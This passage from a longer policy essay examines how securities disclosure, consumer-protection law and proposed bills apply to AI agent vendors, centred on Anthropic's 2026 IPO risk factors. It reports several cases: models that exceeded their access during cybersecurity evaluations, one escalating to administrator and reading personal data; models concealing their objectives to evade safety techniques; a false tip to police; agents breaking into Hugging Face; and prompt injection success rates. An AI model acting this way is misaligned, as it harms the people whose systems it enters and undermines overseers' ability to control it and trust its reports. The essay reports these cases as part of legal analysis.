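A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A flaw that was disastrous for users could be immaterial to investors, unless it also drove away customers or attracted regulators. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If such a flaw cost 10,000 accountants $18,000 each and Anthropic repaid them all, the $180 million would be about 1% of that revenue.

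SEC staff usually review a company's first prospectus and ask for changes, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

The SEC proposed several cuts to company disclosure in 2026. In May it proposed letting many more companies follow lighter rules based on their size and almost any newly listed company raise more money with a short-form registration statement. A November proposal would shorten what companies publish about executives' pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that this proposal, like many other recent SEC proposals, is not final and that existing requirements remain in effect.

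An earlier change may matter more to investors with a grievance. In September 2025 the SEC stopped discouraging companies from going public with bylaws that send shareholders' claims to arbitration. Shareholders of a company with such a bylaw would be in much the same position as OpenAI's users, although some states' company law may not allow these bylaws.

### How a warning protects a forecast

Suppose Anthropic forecasts that its revenue from agents will double, and then a large prompt injection attack drives customers away. Investors sue, saying the forecast misled them. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Anthropic would have a defence if it had labelled the forecast as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. A specific warning about attacks on agents would probably qualify, while a remark that technology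 companies face many risks would not. This defence, called a safe harbour, is especially valuable because a judge can apply it before the investors get access to the company's internal documents.

The safe harbour does not cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The usual justification is that a new company has no record of public forecasts for investors to check, and its insiders know far more than the buyers. Microsoft can therefore use the safe harbour for its annual reports, but Anthropic could not use it for its prospectus.

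Anthropic can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". In 1993, a federal appeals court applied it to bonds that had financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Bondholders had sued over a statement in the prospectus that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The court upheld the dismissal of their claim because the prospectus also explained in detail why the casino might not, including that it had no operating history. Like the safe harbour, the doctrine requires specific warnings.

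Both defences give companies a reason to write many warnings, since an extra one costs almost nothing and may be useful later. They may also improve the warnings. Before 2005, companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that companies at greater risk of a securities suit wrote more risk factors in those years, updated them more, and used more readable language. The threat of litigation seems to have encouraged disclosure, probably because a good warning brings a fairly reliable legal benefit. The legal benefit a vendor gets from a good support page is much less certain.

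### What a false registration statement costs

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for false statements of material fact in a registration statement. It also covers omitted material facts that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled, so a company can be liable for leaving out a risk factor. People who bought the shares do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless, and they usually do not have to show that they read the document. Directors and the banks that manage the sale are also liable unless they prove they investigated reasonably, which gives the banks a strong reason to question the company before it files.

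If Anthropic had concealed a serious breach and its shares were worth $60 when investors sued, people who bought in the IPO at $83 could claim $23 a share. Trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), but someone who paid that price could also claim only $23, because the statute measures the loss from the offering price. If Anthropic proved that $15 of the fall was unrelated to the breach, the claim would shrink to $8.

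Even so, the total could be large. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a loss of $23 on every share sold would come to about $22.5 billion. Investors would probably recover much less. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must trace their shares to the registration statement, which is hard once employees and early backers start selling theirs on the same exchange. The company's shareholders, including some of those suing, also bear the cost of any damages it pays.

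Investors who sue over later reports usually rely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud. They must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission breaches the part of the rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

### Risks that have already happened

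A warning does not protect a company that describes as a possibility something it knows has already happened. In 1996, a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

The leading modern case is *In re Alphabet* (2021), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. According to the complaint, Google's legal and policy staff warned executives that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention, and the company decided not to disclose it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors, which warned that security failures could harm the business, had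 not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held that investors had a valid claim that the reports were misleading, even though Google had fixed the flaw before Alphabet filed them. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

*In re Facebook* (2023) concerned a warning to investors that improper access to user data could harm the company's business and reputation. When Facebook gave the warning, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data, but the scandal that damaged its share price was still a year away. Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented in part, thought the warning was accurate because the business had not yet been harmed. The majority held that a reader would take the warning to mean that no serious misuse of data had happened. By this reasoning, an agent vendor's warning about commercial damage from a large prompt injection attack could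 be misleading if the attack had already occurred, even if no customer had left.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so courts elsewhere can still disagree. The Sixth Circuit took nearly the opposite view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), saying that risk factors warn about the future and are not meant to tell investors what is already going wrong. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are all headquartered in the Ninth Circuit.

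The SEC has applied the same idea to software. In October 2024 it announced that the technology company Unisys would pay a $4 million penalty for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of its data.

### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Several studies have found that the market reacts to risk factors. Critics have long dismissed these disclosures as boilerplate, but the market would not react to them if that were entirely true.

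John Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, examined annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years the risk factor section was compulsory. Companies devoted more space to the kinds of risk they faced most. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances would predict, investors treated it as riskier and valued it less. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, measured year-to-year changes in the number of sentences about risk in about 28,000 annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When that number rose, share prices became more volatile, trading increased, and analysts' forecast revisions varied more.

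Neither study proves that the text caused the reaction, because a company that adds warnings usually has other bad news in the same report. The effect may also have faded, since Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that investors reacted less to risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis. That finding fits the complaint that companies were adding warnings of little value.

Specific wording seems to be more useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software to measure the proportion of words in each risk-factor section that were names, places, dates, percentages or sums of money. Stock prices moved more when companies released sections with a higher proportion, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. The measure is crude, because a trivial paragraph that names five companies scores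 higher than an important one that names none. But it does distinguish a warning that "incidents could occur" from one that names the product and the month.

Investors can also overlook changes in these disclosures. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with earlier versions of the same reports. The companies that changed their wording most later had lower profits, more bankruptcies and worse returns. Betting against them and buying the companies that had changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard risk models predict, though that figure is the highest of several estimates and ignores trading costs. Changes to the risk factors were the most informative. Yet prices barely moved when the reports came out, even though anyone could have compared them with the earlier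 versions.

These findings are compatible if investors notice when a company writes more about risk but miss which sentences changed. Professional readers with money at stake evidently read warnings better than users clicking through approval prompts, but they are not thorough either.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, whose AI business sells Grok, had 38 pages of them in a document of more than 250. Anthropic's section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Reading Anthropic's section at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours. OpenAI has no comparable document because its shares do not trade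 publicly.

Many of the warnings are about agents. Anthropic tells investors that AI systems are becoming "capable of taking consequential actions with less human oversight", and that they could act harmfully at scale without anyone intervening. It was more specific in an earlier draft, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described in September. In that draft, Anthropic said its agents are designed to keep deep access to customers' systems and can run for days, so an error or security flaw could do more harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* gives examples from the draft, including deleting data and carrying out financial transactions, and notes that such actions may be difficult to reverse.

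Anthropic also told investors in the draft that customers and users might bring claims over what its agents do, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Some courts, such as those in some European countries, might refuse to enforce a cap. Even an enforceable cap would be inadequate against someone who never signed the contract, such as the accountant's client, or if very many customers each claimed the maximum.

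Anthropic listed several legal questions as unsettled. One is whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which US law largely shields from claims over what their users post. Similar treatment for agents would remove much of Anthropic's exposure. Another is whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which determines whether the accountant can bring a product-liability claim. A third is when an agent can legally bind the organisation that deployed it. If an agent orders $50,000 of equipment and the deployer is not bound, the supplier may look for someone else to pay.

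Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for an unforeseen result, which is roughly the accountant's question.

Anthropic reports some past events as facts, as the *Alphabet* and *Facebook* decisions encourage companies to do. Mills highlights the company's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. ABC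 News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". If Anthropic had written only "may be circumvented", investors could have brought a claim much like the one against Alphabet.

Anthropic's warnings about its own work are also fairly specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes a passage about the models that write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research. If these models behave in misaligned ways, they could introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. An accounting firm choosing an agent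 would find this useful, but would have little reason to look for it in a share prospectus.

Readers disagree about how candid the document is. Mills calls it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz considers such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate and objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice. The main passage on existential risk supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, about catastrophic risks from AI without enough safeguards, but doesn't say there whether it shares the concerns or how likely the catastrophe is. Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mills is right about the hacking incidents, which Anthropic describes in enough detail for a reader to check.

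Despite its risk warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. Few of them are likely to have spent five hours reading the risk factors.

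But investors may already have allowed for these risks, because Anthropic had talked about most of them for years. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. The most extreme risks are also hard to reflect in a share price, because an investor would gain little from a bet against Anthropic that paid off only if AI wiped out humanity.

### What Anthropic tells users and what it tells investors

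Anthropic's support pages tell users that they remain responsible for Claude's actions, and its terms cap what it will pay. It told investors that users may sue anyway, that the caps may not limit its liability, and that the law is unsettled. A user who read only the support pages and terms would expect to bear the loss from a misdirected tax file, but the warnings to investors would lead them to worry that Anthropic might bear it.

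Anthropic's support page and its prospectus do not contradict each other. The support page states how the company wants to divide responsibility with people who have accepted its terms. The prospectus considers how judges might treat that division, and how they might treat people who never accepted the terms.

But Anthropic evidently considered the uncertainty important enough to disclose to investors, and the sentence on the support page gives users no hint of it, which could cost them money. In experiments, Meirav Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, found that tenants were more likely to give up their legal rights when their lease contained an unenforceable clause. An accountant who reads "You remain responsible" might similarly repay the client without asking a lawyer whether the vendor owes anything.

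Anthropic could reasonably reply that a support page is a poor place for legal analysis, and that every extra sentence distracts from the warnings that might prevent a loss. That is a good argument against adding three paragraphs on unconscionability, but a weaker one against adding a clause such as "although the law may give you rights that our terms don't remove".

The prospectus would help the accountant only slightly in court, even though Anthropic expects opponents to use its statements about risk against it. A judge will decide whether a cap is enforceable as a question of law, without deferring to Anthropic's doubts. The prospectus is better evidence on factual matters, such as whether Anthropic knew that an agent's actions can be hard to reverse.

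The remedies differ much more than the wording. Suppose the accountant had also bought ten Anthropic shares in the IPO for $830, and they fell to $60 each because the registration statement concealed a breach. The accountant could claim the $230 loss without having read the prospectus or proving that anyone was careless. For the $18,000 lost through the agent, the accountant would have to prove a breach of contract and could recover at most $240 under the cap.

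### Which securities rules would suit product warnings

The rule against describing a past event as hypothetical would transfer easily to AI agent vendors. If a vendor's support page says that a malicious email "could" make its agent forward files, when the vendor knows this has already happened to users, the vendor is misleading them in much the same way as Alphabet's reports allegedly misled investors. Consumer-protection law already forbids misleading half-truths, so regulators would mainly need evidence of what the vendor knew and when.

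Securities law can also apply to a page written for customers. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds after hackers used one of its products to get into its customers' networks. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about risk factors, because SolarWinds had warned investors of such attacks in stark terms. The judge let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website exaggerated its password and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false. But a listed vendor whose support page overstates its agent's safeguards may face claims from investors as well as users.

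The update schedule for securities filings would also be useful for agent warnings. Product law sometimes requires a seller to warn about a danger it discovers after the sale, but it sets no timetable. A vendor could review its agent warnings every quarter and state whether they had materially changed, and it would be taking a legal risk if it wrongly said they had not. The SEC's public database keeps every dated version of a filing, so anyone can compare Anthropic's October prospectus with its November amendments line by line. A dated archive of support pages would cost vendors very little and would show which warning was online on the day of the leak.

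Specific wording should help users too, because the number of malicious emails an agent has obeyed is more informative than a statement that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". But the evidence from analysts doesn't prove this, since analysts are paid to read such details and most users will never open the page.

Investors who don't read a filing also get some protection from those who do. If fund managers read about the hacking incidents and offer less for the shares, a retail investor pays less as well. Something similar could happen with products if enough well-informed customers refused to buy a risky agent and the vendor improved it for everyone. But so few software shoppers open a licence agreement that they probably can't influence a vendor. Large deployers with security teams might have more effect, though they could also negotiate better terms for themselves and leave the standard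 ones unchanged.

The banks that sell an IPO are liable for a false prospectus, so they have their own reason to check it. No one with similar liability checks a vendor's support page. An independent tester might do this for agents if it were liable for careless work, but it would charge for the risk, and a small vendor might not be able to afford the fee.

A safe harbour for products, in which a clear warning defeated a claim, would be a much worse idea than the one for securities forecasts. Investors who read that a forecast may fail can offer a lower price or buy something else. They can also limit their losses by putting only 1% of their savings into the company. An accountant can decide whether to connect a mailbox to an AI agent, but the tax files in it belong to clients, who have no say and get no discount for the risk.

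## How voluntary disclosures feed into regulation

US law required Anthropic to warn investors, but Anthropic and other vendors were mostly free to decide what to tell users about their agents. These voluntary statements can influence the rules vendors face later. Lawmakers can turn a common disclosure practice into a legal duty, and officials can learn about a danger from a vendor's description of it. A regulator can hold a vendor to its promises to consumers. Lawmakers can also accept disclosure in place of stricter rules, as the US Congress once did for cigarettes.

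### Voluntary practices that became law

The California Legislature openly drew on industry practice in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It wrote in the bill's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It concluded that reporting should be mandatory and standardised.

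SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model of that size, they must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outsiders took part. These larger developers must also publish a framework for managing such risks, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A similar rule for support pages would have required Microsoft to explain why it softened its advice about Windows agents.

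Almost everything in these documents concerns catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A leak that cost each victim $18,000 would have to affect 55,556 people to exceed $1 billion. The statute's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own framework, so an exaggerated claim about email security would not violate it.

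New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law, after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules and might ask for more information about agents, but only from developers the statute covers.

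The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Model providers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act, whose duties for such models began on 2 August 2025. Meta refused to sign when the code came out. Signatories with the most capable models promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish on their websites, while the EU requires them to report to regulators.

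| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Model providers that sign, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
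| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Act's duties for models began 2 August 2025 |
| Separate report for an agent product | No | No | No |

These documents do mention agents, because a developer may test how its model behaves as one. But SB 53 does not require the prompt injection results in Anthropic's system cards, so Anthropic could stop publishing them and still comply. Lawmakers turned the voluntary practice of publishing catastrophic-risk frameworks into a requirement, but an accountant choosing an email agent has little reason to read those frameworks.

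### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for complete systems, which can apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent counts as a system under the Act even when another company supplies the model. They also found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and security in testing, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and how people should oversee it. The instructions are close to the agent card that an accounting firm would want, and they would be compulsory.

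The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, Article 13 would probably not apply to the accountant's agent. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices, unless it assesses people's creditworthiness. Sorting a mailbox is closer to processing invoices.

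A vendor's own statements can determine how the Act classifies its agent. The Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, which is defined partly by the vendor's instructions and advertising. If a vendor states that its general-purpose agent is not for recruitment, and an accounting firm uses it to rank job applicants anyway, the firm can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 13.

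Deployers are also legally required to follow the instructions when they use a high-risk system. If the instructions require a person to check each rejection before the agent sends it, a firm that skips the check breaks the law. A good instruction may well protect applicants, but it also gives the vendor a strong argument that any harm was the firm's fault.

### Disclosures that alert officials

Officials can react quickly when a company discloses an incident. On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The order came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given police a false tip in a test, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

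Officials were already worried about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so Anthropic's disclosure may not have prompted the warning, although the timing suggests it did. Hugging Face first reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On the same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill about consumer agents, and cited the attack in support. He had released a draft on 29 June, so the disclosure strengthened the case for the bill but did not inspire it.

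There is much less evidence that officials learn from general warnings of the kind on support pages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, relied on its own tests for its best-known work on hijacked agents, so it had little need of a vendor's statement that "the risk is not zero". In January 2025, under an earlier name, the center reported that new attacks had raised the success rate against an agent built on an Anthropic model from 11% to 81%. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

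A year later, the centre publicly asked companies and researchers for information about agent security, which gave vendors a more direct way to share what they knew. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can go further and order companies to answer questions. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that lawmakers writing chatbot rules need empirical evidence and that the agency's study of the chatbot industry could supply it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

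Companies that disclose incidents may also attract investigators. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator that had reported on the Hugging Face attack. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside test environments. The FTC has good reason to investigate such incidents, but doing so may discourage companies from disclosing future ones.

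SB 53 deals with this partly by making some reports compulsory and keeping them out of public records. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals every year. But it may pass individual reports to other state agencies, so companies get less protection than pilots who report mistakes to NASA. The law's narrow definition of an incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, so a vendor would not have to report the stolen tax file.

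### Promises that regulators can enforce

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It considers the overall impression, so a warning in small print does not correct the impression left by a misleading headline. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. States have similar laws.

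In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-assisted scanners could detect weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

A Texas case from the same year involved a figure more like the attack success rates in system cards. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would either explain what the measure meant and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor.

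For agents, that settlement would require more context than vendors usually give. An ordinary reader of Anthropic's support page for Chrome could mistake its rate of under 0.08% for the chance that something goes wrong during a task. A sentence explaining that the rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed would prevent this.

Deception law also makes vague disclosures safer for vendors than precise ones. A vendor needs evidence for any rate it publishes, but a regulator can't disprove a disclosure that says only that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk." The vendor can lose that advantage if it also advertises the agent as safe for confidential files, because the FTC can demand evidence for that claim.

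Regulators have mostly used deception law against sales claims. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counts at least 13 FTC actions over AI since September 2024, all about marketing. The count may not be exact, but the focus on marketing fits FTC Chair Ferguson's position. He told Congress in April 2026 that the FTC would pursue deceptive AI claims but should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

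A more recent FTC proposal could reach further because it relies on what consumers assume about a product. In July 2026, the FTC suggested that companies might deceive consumers by distorting an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Reed Smith quotes its reasoning that consumers expect accurate answers and "have no basis to believe" otherwise. People who connect a mailbox to an agent similarly expect it to follow their instructions and not a stranger's, so selling the agent without disclosing the risk of prompt injection might also be deceptive. The FTC may not intend this reading, since the proposal is about political bias and responds to a presidential order on state AI laws.

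Ferguson spoke directly about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and argued that companies use human-sounding language about them to avoid responsibility for results the companies caused. When a person tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He opposed new laws for now and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed records of who authorised each task and with what permissions. That is sensible advice, although Ferguson's remarks at the event do not create a legal standard.

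His comparison does not settle the accountant's case, because the accountant told the tool to sort the mailbox and the attacker told it to forward the tax file. The records would show this clearly, but not whether the vendor should have prevented it.

Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC can enforce the commitments that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding". The FTC can hold a company legally to a published promise if the promise mattered to consumers and the company broke it. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes a passage in which the companies say they "believe" each of them is responsible for developing its technology safely, and a regulator can't easily prove that a company violated a statement of belief. The document also describes controls and audits that companies should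 adopt, and an announcement that a company had adopted them would be much easier to enforce.

Even a successful case would do little for the accountant. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. But the FTC can get an order, with fines if the company later violates it, which would mainly protect future customers.

### What the cigarette label did to lawsuits

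In 1965, Congress accepted a label in place of stricter rules. After the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, the FTC adopted a rule requiring a warning on cigarette packs and in advertisements that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Before the rule took effect, Congress replaced it with a milder label, which appeared on packs from 1966: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The FTC could not require warnings in advertisements until 1969.

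In 1969, Congress passed a second act that strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The act also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the label. Most readers would take this as a limit on state legislatures.

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, developed lung cancer, and sued three cigarette companies in 1983. She died the following year, and her family continued the case. A jury found that Liggett, one of the companies, should have warned smokers before 1966, but awarded no damages for that failure because it considered Cipollone 80% responsible. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's advertisements had made false assurances about health.

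In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court decided which of the family's claims the labelling laws allowed. It held that the 1965 act barred none of them, but that a "requirement" in the 1969 act included duties courts enforce by awarding damages. The family therefore could not argue that, after 1969, the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising, or that cheerful advertisements had cancelled out the label. The family could still sue over broken promises, false statements of fact, conspiracy to hide the dangers, and careless testing or research.

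The Cipollone family gave up their case a few months after the ruling, but the surviving claims helped later plaintiffs. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court allowed smokers to sue under a state deception law over cigarettes sold as "light".

If a similar law covered agents and the vendor displayed the official warning, the accountant might be unable to argue that the vendor should have put a better warning on the screen for connecting a mailbox, or that its advertising had undermined the official one. The accountant could still sue if the vendor had falsely promised that files would stay private.

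A compulsory warning blocks state-law claims only if Congress intends it to or state law conflicts with the federal rule. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. Although federal regulators had approved the drug's label, the Supreme Court upheld her award for inadequate warnings in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), because the manufacturer could have strengthened the label and Congress had not barred such claims. Cigarette companies gained their protection from one clause about state law, and the label alone would not have provided it.

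### Federal bills that would change who pays

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025 is the proposal closest to the cigarette bargain. It would shield AI developers from many civil suits if they met certain disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, which adapts the network's reports. The bill as introduced covered errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI for their clients. In return, developers had to publish a model card and a description of how the model should behave, and document the model's known failures.

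An accountant sorting client mail might well be such a professional. If a court counted the forwarded file as an error, the vendor would owe nothing under this bill, provided it had published the required documents and had not acted recklessly. This protection goes further than the cigarette law's, which left claims over careless testing in place. The argument for it is that professionals can read technical documents and choose their tools accordingly, which is more plausible for a hospital with technical staff than for an accountant working alone.

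Most of the other proposals would make disclosure less useful as a defence. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A separate part of the bill covers "unconscionable" limits on liability and could threaten the caps in vendors' terms. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. A stronger state claim might therefore survive.

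Warner's AI AGENT Act is the bill most clearly about agent products. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers of consumer agents would have to register with the FTC before using the access to online platforms that the bill would create. They would owe users duties of care and loyalty that a contract could not waive, so a provider could not escape them by stating that the user is responsible for everything. Providers certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though others could rebut this with evidence. The bill does not settle who bears the loss after a prompt injection.

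At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called agents "a product" and said their makers should be liable for reckless design. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough and wanted to ensure they were not "empty declarations". Other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that deception law and ordinary state tort law could already support civil claims, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

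Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal hacking law. LaCasse describes plans to introduce the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main provisions. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

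Both tests depend on knowledge, so disclosures could provide much of the evidence. A system card that reports strong hacking skills would help prove what the developer knew. A deployer that had received a clear warning would also find it harder to plead ignorance. This would increase the deployer's legal exposure without necessarily reducing the developer's, since the developer would still need to take reasonable precautions.

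Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. A warning is mainly evidence of care, so it would matter much less under the draft.

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". This reverses the cigarette bargain, because lawsuits would replace regulation. This approach can succeed only if injured people can win in court. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law". The accountant's $18,000 claim has the same problem because of the economic loss rule and the liability cap.

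Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether agent disclosure should be mandatory

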